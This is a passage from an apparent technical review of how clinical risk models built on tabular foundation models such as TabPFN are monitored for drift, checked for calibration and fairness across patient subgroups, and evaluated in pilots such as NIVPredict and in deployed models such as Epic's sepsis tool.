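Outcomes can take months to arrive, so a warning based on patients' characteristics alone would be valuable. Nguyen and colleagues developed CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) to give such warnings for TabPFN and TabICL.

1. The hospital sets aside an *anchor*, a group of earlier patients with known outcomes who are not in the context. Nguyen and colleagues used 128.
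2. It draws another batch of 128 earlier patients and records the network's predictions for them.
3. The software briefly retrains the network's last layers with two aims: to predict the anchor patients' outcomes correctly, and to contradict its own recorded predictions for the batch. It then notes the log-loss on the anchor and restores the network.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for K batches of earlier patients (50 in the experiments), which shows how large the anchor loss normally is.
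5. It does the same with a batch of new patients, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. If the anchor loss falls in the lowest share α of the earlier values, usually 5%, it raises an alarm.

The two aims conflict when the batch resembles the anchor, because the network cannot reverse its predictions for one group without worsening those for similar patients in the other. When the new patients are very different, it can reverse its predictions for them with little effect on those for the anchor, so an unusually *low* loss is a warning sign that the population has changed.

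If nothing has changed, the new loss is equally likely to take any place among the K + 1 values, so the probability of a false alarm is at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

With α = 5% and K = 50, the bound on the false alarm rate is 7%, or between three and four false alarms a year for a hospital that tests one batch a week. Nguyen and colleagues measured average rates between 6.4% and 6.8%. The bound holds only if the hospital fixes all settings in advance. It does not apply to Nguyen and colleagues' main results, because they chose the speed of retraining separately for each data set, using batches they knew to be shifted. One fixed setting did about as well on average.

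Three of their data sets come from hospitals. The last two columns give the share of new batches that set off an alarm.

| Data | Earlier patients, then new ones | Accuracy of TabPFN | Alarms, TabPFN | Alarms, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Heart Disease | Cleveland, then Hungary | 82%, then 67% | 71% | 71% |
| Camelyon17, images of tissue converted to columns | Three hospitals, then another | 95%, then 86% | 19% | 100% |
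| Diabetes Readmission | Emergency admissions, then planned ones | 89%, then 91% | 92% | 100% |

CALD missed nearly a third of the batches of Hungarian heart patients, although the model was wrong for one in three of these patients. It flagged almost every batch of planned diabetes admissions, even though accuracy had risen slightly. Simpler monitors also have trouble telling harmful shifts from harmless ones. A standard measure of distance from the context patients flagged every batch in both groups. TabPFN's weak result on the tissue images seems to come from the retraining speed, because the fixed setting separated shifted from unshifted batches almost perfectly on those images.

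Some of the apparently false alarms on the diabetes data may have been justified. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful when accuracy drops by more than 4.8 points, but accuracy is a poor measure of whether predicted risks are correct. On these data, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.9% for both standard and drift-resilient TabPFN, which would happen if both predicted "no readmission" for nearly everyone. If so, the rise only reflects a fall in the readmission rate, from about 11% to 9%, and the predicted risks could well have become too high.

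The theory behind CALD covers fewer cases than the method is used for. Nguyen and colleagues proved that a shifted batch leads to a lower anchor loss on average if the new patients are different enough. They estimated whether ten data sets met this condition, and none did. They also measured directly how strongly the two retraining aims interfere with each other, and on nine of the ten the difference was in the direction the proof requires. The two weakest results were for a set of photographs and the heart patients.

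They also showed why no monitor of this type can perfectly separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Accuracy falls only if the new batch contains more of the patients the model gets wrong, but CALD reacts to any change in the patient mix. It does not cover pure label shifts, concept shifts or plain miscalibration. If a new treatment halved the risk of model A's sicker patients without changing any of their characteristics, CALD would not raise an alert, even though the predictions for that group would be twice the true risk.

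### Checking predictions against outcomes

A hospital therefore still has to compare predicted with actual events. Large errors show up quickly once the outcomes are known. If the average predicted risk is 80%, about 80 of the next 100 stroke patients should have the event, with a standard deviation of about four. If only 55 do, the result is about six standard deviations too low. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and a rise in the event rate from 10% to 12% reaches two standard deviations only after about 900 patients.

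A fall in the event count may mean that doctors acted on the predictions and prevented some events. Recalibrating to the lower count would then reduce the predicted risks of patients who still need treatment.

For a slow outcome, most of the delay is unavoidable. If the outcome is death or dependency at six months, doctors will have used the wrong risk estimates for half a year before anyone can count it. Monitoring an earlier outcome in the meantime is sensible, but it can give false reassurance. It would have done so in the International Stroke Trial, where the rate of death within 14 days did not shift between the same two populations.

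## Performance in subgroups of patients

Comparing predicted with actual events over all patients can also miss an error that affects only some of them. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of 10%, but the true risk is 9% for 80% of the patients and 14% for the other 20%. Of 1,000 patients, 72 in the larger group and 28 in the smaller one will have the event. The total is the 100 that the model predicts, so the calibration intercept and the ICI are both 0, but the predictions for the smaller group are four percentage points too low. If doctors treat patients with a predicted risk above 12%, they will treat nobody in that group, although everyone in it should qualify.

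An overall recalibration can't fix this, because it changes the same predicted risk in the same way for everyone. Here it would leave the 10% unchanged, since that is already right on average. The correction has to depend on the group. Adding 0.38 to the log-odds for the smaller group and subtracting 0.12 for the larger group gives the true risks of 14% and 9%. A hospital would have to estimate these corrections from each group's own outcomes. With 200 patients from the smaller group, the standard error would be about 0.2, or roughly half the correction.

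### Checking each group

Studies usually group patients by sex, age, ethnicity and hospital. For each group, a study should report the number of patients and events, the average predicted risk, the observed event rate with a confidence interval and, if there are enough events, the calibration intercept and slope. It should also report the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate (the share of patients without the event that the model flags) at the threshold doctors will use.

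Errors in small groups are hard to detect. In the example, a study with 300 patients from the smaller group would have 42 expected events. The four-point error would be about two standard errors, so the study would detect it only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require nearly 600 patients from that group, or about 3,000 patients in all.

Many studies have few people in each subgroup. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* reports calibration slopes for a random forest that range from 0.70 in 25 people with little schooling to 2.58 in 77 people aged 60 to 69. Most of the slopes were well above 1, so the model's predicted risks were probably too close to the average for nearly everyone. The differences between subgroups may be due to chance.

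Calibration estimates are more useful in larger subgroups. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* tested a model on 9,806 intensive-care patients. The model's average predicted risk was off by 2.4 percentage points for 895 Black patients and by 3.0 points in the opposite direction for 1,826 patients of other or unknown ethnicity. If about 10% of these patients died, the standard errors are roughly 1.0 and 0.7 points, so the second error is very unlikely to be due to chance. The first error is less certain to be real, because the study examined many groups without adjusting for multiple comparisons. The researchers marked both groups for recalibration before any use of the model.

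Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) planned the patient groups in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* in advance, which guards against picking the most striking results afterwards. Their model is an ordinary logistic regression with sex and Black race among its predictors. Such a regression exactly reproduces the event rates of women and of Black patients in the data used to fit it, so agreement between predicted and observed rates in these groups can be tested only in new patients. Harris and colleagues also explain the ratio of observed to expected events the wrong way round. A ratio above 1 means that the predicted risks are too low.

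A model can pass calibration checks by sex and by age but fail for combinations of the two. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women, and the true risk is 14% for younger men and older women and 6% for the other two groups. A prediction of 10% for everyone would be right on average for each sex and each age band, but off by four percentage points in all four groups. No study can check every combination, however. Two sexes, four age bands, four ethnic groups and five hospitals make 160 combinations, and 10,000 patients with an event rate of 10% would provide an average of about six events for each. A study therefore has to choose the few combinations for which there is a medical reason for concern.

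Patients can also be grouped by hospital. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of lung cancer models, compared sensitivity and false-alarm rates between centres. For the model with the largest significant difference in sensitivity, the researchers then re-estimated the intercept separately for each centre.

### Equal error rates or calibrated risks

Fairness studies usually measure error rates instead of calibration. *Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group. *Equal opportunity* requires the same sensitivity in each group, and *equalised odds* also requires the same false-positive rate. Researchers report the gap between groups, which is ideally 0.

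These measures can conflict with calibration. In the following invented example, each patient has a predicted risk of either 6% or 20%, every prediction is correct, and the model flags patients whose predicted risk is above 10%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 6% and at 20% | 500 and 500 | 800 and 200 |
| Event rate | 13% | 8.8% |
| Events flagged | 100 of 130 (77%) | 40 of 88 (45%) |
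| False alarms | 400 of 870 (46%) | 160 of 912 (18%) |

Patients with the same risk get the same treatment, yet both error rates differ widely because the first group contains more high-risk patients. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general relation from the definitions. With π for the event rate and PPV for the share of flagged patients who have the event,

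false-alarm rate = sensitivity × π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same PPV but different event rates, their false-alarm rates must differ.

A similar argument applies to the risks themselves, without any threshold. Let m₁ be the average predicted risk of patients with the event and m₀ that of patients without it. In a calibrated group the overall average equals the event rate, so π = πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀, which rearranges to

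π/(1 − π) = m₀/(1 − m₁)

If a model is calibrated in two groups with the same m₁ and m₀, the groups must therefore have the same event rate, unless the model predicts perfectly (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0).

Groups with equal sensitivity can have very different false-alarm rates. In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 56% of patients aged 65 or over needed admission, compared with 31% of younger adults, and the AUC was about 0.81 in both groups. A flag with the same sensitivity and PPV in both groups would have a false-alarm rate 2.8 times as high among the older patients. *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models in predicting 72-h emergency department unscheduled return visits* reports that a neural network had a sensitivity of about 80% to 83% in every age group, and presents this as evidence of fairness. However, the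 published accuracies imply that among patients who did not return, the network falsely flagged about 16% of those aged 18 to 40 and about 39% of those over 65.

When doctors compare a predicted risk with a treatment threshold, calibration within groups should come first, because the net-benefit guarantee of moderate calibration then holds for each group, not just on average over all patients. Forcing error rates to be equal across groups generally means using different thresholds for different groups or reporting incorrect risks. But calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that gives everyone in a small group the group's average risk is calibrated in that group, even though its predictions don't identify which patients need treatment. The group's error rates would reveal this problem.

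Ratios of error rates between subgroups should be reported with the rates themselves. In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure patients*, among patients with one type of heart failure, the share of events that a model missed was 0.78 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. An adjustment raised the ratio to 0.87, closer to equality, but the ratio alone does not show whether the model then missed fewer events among White patients or more among Black patients.

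### What clinical studies of TabPFN report

None of the nine clinical studies of TabPFN appears to report calibration separately by sex, age or ethnicity, although a supplement may contain such an analysis. The nine include studies by Yang and colleagues on asthma, by Xu and colleagues on kidney injury and by Wu and colleagues on several hospital data sets. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, which predicts outcomes after a stroke, reports a single ECE of 0.05 for all test patients. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* reports a single pooled calibration curve.

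In the lung tumour study, Liu and colleagues compared TabPFN's accuracy across tumour types. At the second hospital, TabPFN was more accurate for low-grade tumours than for the others on all outcomes but one. Patients with low-grade tumours have the best prognosis, so a model can be right about most of them just by predicting survival. The comparison does not show whether the risks predicted for these patients were correct.

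*Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) comes closest to a subgroup check. It applied TabPFN v2 to health survey data with conformal prediction, which returns a range or set of answers meant to contain the true one for 90% of people. It then checked how often the true answer was included in each demographic group. That is useful, but it does not test whether 14% of people with a predicted risk of 14% have the event. The analysis also required fasting blood samples, which excluded people from minority groups more often.

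### A small or absent group in the context

TabPFN's predictions for a small group depend on how much weight the network gives to that group's own members in the context. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) measured this for TabPFN-3 on artificial data. Two groups each made up 45% of the context, and two others made up 5% each. The network gave 97% of the weight to a typical new case's own group when that group was large, but only 23% when it was small. When all four groups were equally common in the test, accuracy averaged about 66% but was about 31% in the worst group.

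Weights like these could produce the error in the two-group example. If 23% of the weight goes to patients with an event rate of 14% and 77% to patients with a rate of 9%, and the weights within each group do not depend on the outcome, the predicted risk is

0.23 × 14% + 0.77 × 9% = 10.2%

The network can reasonably borrow from the larger group when the context contains few patients from the smaller one. If it contains 20, about three should have the event, but there is a 5% chance that none does, so a prediction based on those 20 alone would be very unreliable. How much the network should borrow depends on how often groups really differ, which it learns from the artificial tables used in training. If the context contains no patients from the smaller group, the prediction depends on the other patients and those tables.

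*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) tested the effect of under-representing a group in the training data. In a data set of 303 heart patients, removing 70% of the women with high cholesterol from the training data hardly changed TabPFN's accuracy (97% instead of 98%) but doubled its equalised-odds gap from 0.04 to 0.08. A similar removal on bank data reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.18, so the effect is inconsistent. The heart result needs particular caution because each reduced training set reportedly had 500 records, more than the whole data set contains. Some patients may therefore appear more than once, perhaps in both the context and the test set, which would help explain the high accuracy.

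Discarding patients from the larger group to balance the context has drawbacks. In the two-group example, if the balanced context had no column for the group, the network would predict 11.5% for everybody, which is 2.5 points too low for the smaller group and 2.5 too high for the larger one. The overall average would no longer be right either. With a column for the group, the network could separate the two, but it would have fewer patients to learn from.

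Matching the context to the population by its averages can also make predictions much worse. In *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets*, Abdullah (2026) found that, across 15 small public data sets, contexts built to match each column's average closely lowered the AUC by up to 0.5 because their rows were too similar to one another. If the context has the same average age and blood pressure as the hospital's patients, that is therefore no evidence that it includes the unusual ones.

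### Three attempts to reduce the gaps

Researchers have tried three ways to improve performance in subgroups. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, selected the context records for TabPFN v2, TabICL and TabDPT. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, changed the pretraining to produce a small network called FairTFM. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN-3 and four other networks to improve performance for the worst-off group. Very little of the data is clinical, and all three teams measured accuracy and gaps in error rates, not calibration.

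| | Choosing the context | FairTFM | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Health data | 1 of 8 data sets, a US health survey | 2 of 132 tasks, both on readmission to 130 US hospitals | None of 6 data sets |
| Other data | Income, employment, commuting, credit and others | Mostly a US census survey | Income, marketing, credit default, shopping, taxi trips |
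| Main result | Sensitivity gap from 5.5 to 3.3 points (income data) | Sensitivity gap of 5.6 points, against 9.2 for TabPFN-2.5 (12 tasks outside the census survey) | Accuracy in the worst group from 48% to 73% (five data sets) |
| Overall performance | Accuracy from 80.8% to 80.1% | AUC of 0.803, against 0.828 | Mean group accuracy from 74% to 79% |

The best method for choosing the context used a second model to predict each person's group from the other columns. Kenfack and colleagues then kept only the records for which this model could not determine the group at 95% confidence, so that the context revealed little about group membership. The method worked well on the income data. But on the health survey, which asked people whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes, the sensitivity gap between racial groups rose from 1.8 to 3.2 points. The results varied so much between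 runs that the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

Including equal numbers from each group in the context barely reduced the gaps between groups. Kenfack and colleagues conclude that unequal representation alone does not explain the gaps, and suggest historical or measurement bias as likely causes. Their experiment is a weak test of the role of representation, because in six of the eight data sets the groups were men and women, who are usually present in similar numbers.

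A third method removed from every column the part that correlates with the group. When it was applied to both the context and the new records, it left a pattern from which TabPFN could reconstruct the group with 100% accuracy, and the sensitivity gap on the income data grew to 27 points. A hospital that tried to remove ethnicity from its data this way could make ethnicity easier to infer.

FairTFM was trained on artificial tables, with one column of each chosen as the group. The network learned to predict the outcome while removing information from its internal representation that could predict the group. A setting controls how strongly training suppresses this information. The user marks the group column in the context but does not need to know the new patient's group. At the strongest setting tested, the average sensitivity gap fell to 1.5 points, but the AUC dropped to 0.737. Results for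 hospital readmission appear only within averages over 12 tasks, so they could be much better or worse than those averages.

Suppressing information about the group is a doubtful aim for clinical risks, because it makes sense only if the recorded difference in risk is wrong. In the two-group example, a network with no information about the group has to predict 10% for everyone. This prediction gets a perfect score on demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, since at any threshold it flags either everybody or nobody, but it is four percentage points too low for the smaller group.

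Kim and colleagues' method needs no group labels. It clusters the training records within each outcome and treats the clusters as groups. It then adjusts the 8,320 parameters (about 0.016% of TabPFN-3) that control how the model weights the context for a new case, with most emphasis on the cluster with the largest loss. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 49% to 71% for TabPFN-3.5. On income data from three American states, the gain for TabPFN-3 was only about four points.

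In these tests, each group is defined by both a characteristic and the outcome, such as women with high incomes. The worst-performing group probably often consists of people with the rarer outcome, because a model with a 50% cut-off seldom flags them. Much of the improvement could therefore come from inflating the predicted risk of the rarer outcome, as rebalancing does. Anyone who adapts a clinical model in this way should recalibrate it and check each group again.

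### When the recorded outcome is biased

All these checks take the recorded outcome as the truth. The best-known failure of that assumption predates tabular foundation models. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra help with managing their care. The algorithm predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection, they had 26% more chronic conditions. By the paper's estimate, removing this disparity would raise the share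 of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Checking calibration by ethnicity, with cost as the outcome, would have found little wrong. The same can happen with a tabular foundation model, because its predictions depend on the outcomes recorded in its context. Suppose 14% of a group have a disease but doctors diagnose only 60% of those cases. The recorded rate is then 8.4%, and a model that predicts 8.4% looks perfectly calibrated on test patients from the same records. The diabetes survey has this weakness, because it counts people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy, and some groups see doctors less often than others.

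Follow-up can also distort the outcome. Harris and colleagues included only patients who had a cardiovascular event within three years or returned to the health system after that. They could not know what happened to the rest, but excluding people who stayed well and never came back inflates the event rate. If one group leaves the health system more often, its recorded risk rises for that reason alone. To find such errors, researchers need an outcome measured in the same way for everyone, such as a blood glucose test in a random sample of each group.

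## Prospective studies and experience with risk models in use

Most of the studies described so far evaluated predictions using finished records. When a doctor needs a risk estimate, staff are still adding to the record, and the prediction may affect what they do next.

### From the research table to the bedside

A research table normally holds one value per variable for each patient, but not the time when that value became known. For example, a nurse might draw blood at 8 o'clock and the laboratory might report the lactate at 10. If the result is recorded under the time of the draw, a model tested on predictions at 9 o'clock will use a lactate value that would not yet be available in practice.

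With a tabular foundation model, a missing value can also mean something different at the bedside than it did in the past records used as context. As explained earlier, TabPFN-3.5 can treat a missing lactate as a sign that the patient did not look very ill. At the bedside, the value may be missing because a worried doctor ordered the test only ten minutes ago. Both cases are coded the same way, so the network may lower the predicted risk for a patient who is getting worse. A hospital can avoid this by building the context from what each past patient's record contained at the same point in their stay, including the gaps. To do so, its database has to store when each result arrived.

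Staff record some predictors, such as diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, only after the decision. Severity scores are a less obvious example. SAPS II, a common intensive care score, normally uses the worst values from a patient's first 24 hours in the unit, so a study that treats it as a baseline measurement may give the model information from the following day.

*P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model ran on live data for 90 days without showing its alerts to staff, and its requests for data from the record system failed intermittently. Only about 4% of its alerts were correct, although this was significantly better than the unit's existing warning tool.

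Alerts help only if somebody acts on them. If a model flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and staff respond to half of its alerts, at most 40% of those patients can benefit. Staff may respond to fewer than half when there are 25 alerts for each true event.

### Predictions that bring about the outcome

When staff do act, they change the outcomes later used to judge the model, which can produce the self-fulfilling prophecies that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe (see the first section). An invented example shows how large the effect can be.

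A hospital treats 1,000 seriously ill patients, 500 of them frail. Half of the frail patients die with treatment, and 90% would die without it. The hospital buys a model from another hospital, where doctors seldom treated frail patients, so the model predicts a 90% risk of death for frail patients. It correctly predicts a 20% risk for the others. At first, doctors don't see its predictions and treat everyone. Then they start to see the predictions and withhold treatment from anyone with a predicted risk above 80%.

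| | Model runs unseen | Doctors act on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 500 frail patients (predicted 90%) | 250 (50%) | 450 (90%) |
| Deaths among 500 other patients (predicted 20%) | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Average predicted and actual risk | 55% and 35% | 55% and 55% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Once doctors act on the model, its calibration is perfect and its AUC is much higher, but 200 more patients have died. Monitoring that compares predictions with outcomes would show a great improvement.

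A tabular foundation model can pick up this effect without being retrained. If the hospital refreshes the context with patients from the model's first year in use, the context will contain 450 deaths among 500 frail patients, and the network will predict a risk of death of about 90% for the next frail patient. Adding a column for treatment would help only if some frail patients had still been treated.

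When doctors act on a prediction and prevent some of the events, a helpful model appears to overestimate risk. van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in the setting they analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, so it was useless for the decision. Good calibration after deployment is therefore a strange goal for a model meant to change treatment. Doctors choosing a treatment need to know the risk with and without it, and an ordinary prediction model gives neither unless everyone in its development data received the same care.

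### The ventilation pilot in Stoke-on-Trent

The tabular foundation model that has come closest to clinical use predicts failure of non-invasive ventilation, which supports breathing through a mask. If the treatment fails, the patient needs a tube in the windpipe (intubation), and delay makes death more likely.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN helps clinicians predict intubation* reports that the model correctly predicted 22 of 24 outcomes (92%) in a pilot at University Hospitals of North Midlands, an NHS trust. The full results, in *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* (Yu, Saffaran and colleagues, 2026), are less impressive. Between December 2024 and November 2025, the tool was right about 48 of 57 patients (84%). If those 57 include the first 24, it was right about 26 of the other 33 (79%). Predicting success for every patient would have been right for 42 of the 57 (74%).

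NIVPredict is a web form that uses TabPFN to predict whether noninvasive ventilation will succeed or fail, where failure means intubation or death within seven days. TabPFN's context contains data from 665 patients in RENOVATE, a Brazilian trial. A clinician enters measurements such as breathing rate and blood oxygen level, taken before the mask goes on and again one to two hours later, and the form returns the predicted outcome with a probability.

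| | Brazil, cross-validation | Italy, Spain and the US | North Midlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (failures) | 665 (254) | 422 (175) | 57 (15) |
| Failure rate | 38% | 41% | 26% |
| AUC of NIVPredict | 0.793 | 0.772 | 0.858 |
| AUC of the updated HACOR score | 0.717 | 0.709 (269 patients) | 0.693 |

HACOR is a bedside score based on heart rate, blood acidity, consciousness, oxygenation and breathing rate. Yu and colleagues present the updated version as the best existing score, but SAPS II did slightly better in the North Midlands patients, with an AUC of 0.717. SAPS II is also one of NIVPredict's inputs. Yu and colleagues count it as a baseline measurement, so a hospital that wants to use the tool should check that the SAPS II scores in the context don't use data from after the two-hour mark.

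The rise in AUC at the British hospital is probably not meaningful. With 15 failures, 0.858 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.98, which includes the results from the other countries. The tool found 13 of the 15 failures, a share with a 95% interval of about 60% to 98%. Yu and colleagues also point to a difference in patients. Most of the external patients were in intensive care, where doctors often try the mask on borderline cases. In North Midlands most were on ordinary wards, where doctors often intubate the riskiest patients without trying the mask first.

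The patients also differed in their illness. *Early prediction of non-invasive ventilation outcome using the TabPFN machine learning model* (Yu, Saffaran and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version for patients whose main problem was low oxygen. The 2026 version added 95 patients whose main problem was high carbon dioxide, usually from chronic lung disease or severe obesity. The difference in size between the two versions' contexts suggests that only about 41 of these patients were included in the newer one, eight of whom had ventilation failure. Most of the North Midlands patients were of this kind, which makes the tool's good result there encouraging. However, the model had few such patients in its context, so its predictions must have relied heavily on patients with a different disease.

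The earlier letter also compared TabPFN with XGBoost, and their external AUCs were 0.76 and 0.71 respectively. The later article compares NIVPredict only with clinical scores. A logistic regression on the same 13 predictors might have done as well as NIVPredict, since logistic regression came close in the study of brain haemorrhage by Li and colleagues.

**Calibration.** NIVPredict's probabilities pass through *beta calibration* before the clinician sees them:

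logit(p′) = c + a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p)

When a and b are equal, this is the logistic recalibration described earlier. When they differ, it can correct high and low risks by different amounts. The researchers fitted it on an external validation set. If that set was the same 422 patients, their calibration curve is not independent evidence of good calibration, even though it followed the diagonal closely. The only independent evidence would then come from the 57 British patients. The Brier score for these patients was 0.093, about half the 0.194 that would result from predicting the average risk for everyone. But much of this improvement could come from good ranking, and 15 failures are far too few for a calibration curve.

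Accounts of the pilot differ on whether doctors saw the predictions. According to Prior Labs, only researchers reviewed them, so that the predictions could not influence treatment. ICT&health's *AI tool supports intubation decision in acute respiratory failure* describes doctors who enter measurements and get feedback in real time. Yu and colleagues write that clinicians applied the tool to data collected from the patients, and name the use of retrospective data as a main limitation. This fits Prior Labs' account better, but does not settle the question.

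Doctors who act on NIVPredict's predictions can change its measured accuracy, because intubation is part of the outcome and the doctor decides on it. NIVPredict flagged 20 patients, of whom 13 had a failure. If the treating doctors had trusted it and intubated all 20, every flag would have counted as correct. Its correct predictions would have risen from 48 to 55 of the 57 patients, but seven patients would have been intubated unnecessarily.

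Yu and colleagues conclude that the test confirmed the tool's usability. They report accuracy, calibration and net benefit for the hospital test, but not how many clinicians used the tool, how often they disagreed with it or how long they took to enter the data. They deliberately propose no risk threshold and leave each clinician to decide how much confidence to require. This is honest about the uncertainty, but it would make the tool's effect hard to test because two doctors could respond to the same prediction in opposite ways.

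Yu and colleagues call for prospective studies at several centres, and Prior Labs mentions plans for a randomised trial across NHS hospitals. No registration or result of such a trial has been found.

### A rectal cancer estimator on the web

Some patients with rectal cancer have no detectable tumour left after chemotherapy and radiotherapy. They can postpone surgery, and perhaps avoid it, by having regular checks instead, an approach called watch and wait. However, it is hard to know whose tumour has really gone. Varghese, Ng and colleagues used TabPFN to help choose between surgery and watch and wait in *A Novel Algorithm to Predict Treatment Response After Total Neoadjuvant Therapy*.

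The context holds 308 patients who had surgery after the other treatments. The model predicted complete response, meaning that the pathologist found no cancer in the removed tissue, with an AUC of 0.71 in cross-validation. The researchers then applied the model to 83 patients on watch and wait, where the outcome was a lasting clinical response, with no regrowth or spread. The AUC was again 0.71, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.82.

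This external validation was unusual because the outcome changed as well as the patients. Having no tumour visible under the microscope and having no tumour return after a median of 25 months are related outcomes, but they have different probabilities. Doctors had also chosen the 83 patients because their tumours seemed to have gone. For both reasons, the predicted risks were likely to need correcting. The Brier score was 0.30, worse than predicting 50% for everyone, and recalibration reduced it to 0.17. If the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same 83 patients, 0.17 is too favourable.

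Varghese and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.17 for the surgical patients and interpret it as good calibration. Assigning every patient the event rate as their predicted risk would give the same score if 22% or 78% of patients had the outcome, so neither figure is informative without the event rate.

According to the abstract, the results support using the model to select patients, but the online version, *pcCR prediction*, carries a notice that it is not intended for clinical use. The model is also described as fine-tuned in the abstract but as the base TabPFN on the website, so users can't be sure that the published AUC applies to the website's predictions. Because the validation was in patients already on watch and wait, it cannot show how the model performs among all patients still being considered for that approach.

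Yang and colleagues' asthma study of TabPFN has "prospective validation" in its title, but it reports accuracy and net benefit, not whether patients were diagnosed sooner. Li and colleagues, who also studied TabPFN, call for trials to test whether delaying antithrombotic drugs in high-risk patients improves outcomes without losing the benefit of reopening the artery early. No randomised trial of a tabular foundation model in patient care appears to have reported results by December 2026.

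### The Epic sepsis model

Experience at scale comes from other kinds of model, so it applies to tabular foundation models by analogy. A boosted-tree model and TabPFN compute risks differently, but they use the same hospital data, and the same nurses and doctors receive the alerts.

The best-known case is a sepsis model from Epic, an American company whose record system many hospitals use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone outside Epic published a thorough test of it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

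At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not already received timely antibiotics, so even a perfect response to its alerts could have brought treatment forward for just 7% of them.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at Michigan, helps to explain how a model can look better than this in some evaluations. The study scored the Epic model at different points in a patient's stay. The model ranked patients well across all its predictions, including those made after treatment had begun. But it did little better than chance on predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, because much of its apparent skill came from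 signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

A tabular foundation model could make the same error. If the context includes a column for antibiotics or blood cultures, the model will rely on it, because it predicts sepsis very well in completed records. Epic has since revised its model, and STAT reported in 2022 that the new version is meant to be trained on data from a hospital's own patients before staff use it.

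### A delirium model in use at two hospitals

Delirium is a sudden state of confusion, common in older inpatients and often missed. A 2026 systematic review, *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, found 29 studies, only a minority of which included a prospective evaluation or a test in the clinical workflow. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a random forest used at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Since February 2023, it has scored every patient aged 60 or over on the hospital's ordinary wards each day, using structured data and the text of clinical notes.

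The score appears in the patient list, coloured peach for high risk and green for low, which avoids the common problem of interrupting busy doctors. A dedicated delirium team uses the score to decide whom to assess first.

The displayed number is not a probability of delirium, though. About 5% of the development patients had delirium, but the researchers discarded patients without it until the two groups were equal in the training set. As with TabPFN's rebalancing option, this multiplies the predicted odds by about 19. If the model were otherwise calibrated, the threshold of 0.55 would correspond to a real risk of about 6%. This does little harm to the team's use of the model, which only requires a ranking, but a doctor who read "55%" literally would be badly misled about the patient's risk.

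The delirium model's AUC was 0.82 on older records and 0.94 in live use, where its sensitivity was 83% and its specificity 90%. Models seldom improve like this on new patients. The live evaluation covered 19,615 admissions, but in the same 13 months the team assessed patients in only 3,031 admissions and found delirium in 519. The reported sensitivity, specificity and share of correct flags together imply about 540 cases among the 19,615. The evaluation therefore seems to have counted the roughly 16,600 admissions without an assessment as free of delirium, which may explain the higher AUC.

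Epidemiologists call this verification bias. The model directs the team to high-risk patients, so most of the others are not assessed, and each unassessed patient with a low score counts as a correct prediction. Suppose 3% of the unassessed patients, about 500 people, had undetected delirium, and nearly all of them had low scores. The model would then have flagged about 450 of 1,040 cases, and its sensitivity would be 43% instead of 83%. The team could correct for this bias by also assessing a random sample of low-risk patients, although this takes staff time.

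The effect on care is equally hard to judge. Friedman and colleagues compare the live period with 13 months in 2018 and 2019, before the hospital used any version of the model. The share of assessed patients with delirium rose from 4.6% to 17.1%, partly because the team now concentrates on high-risk patients. The number of cases is more informative, and it rose from 184 to 519 even though fewer admissions had an assessment. The team seems to find more delirium than before, although sicker patients and repeated assessments may have contributed to the increase.

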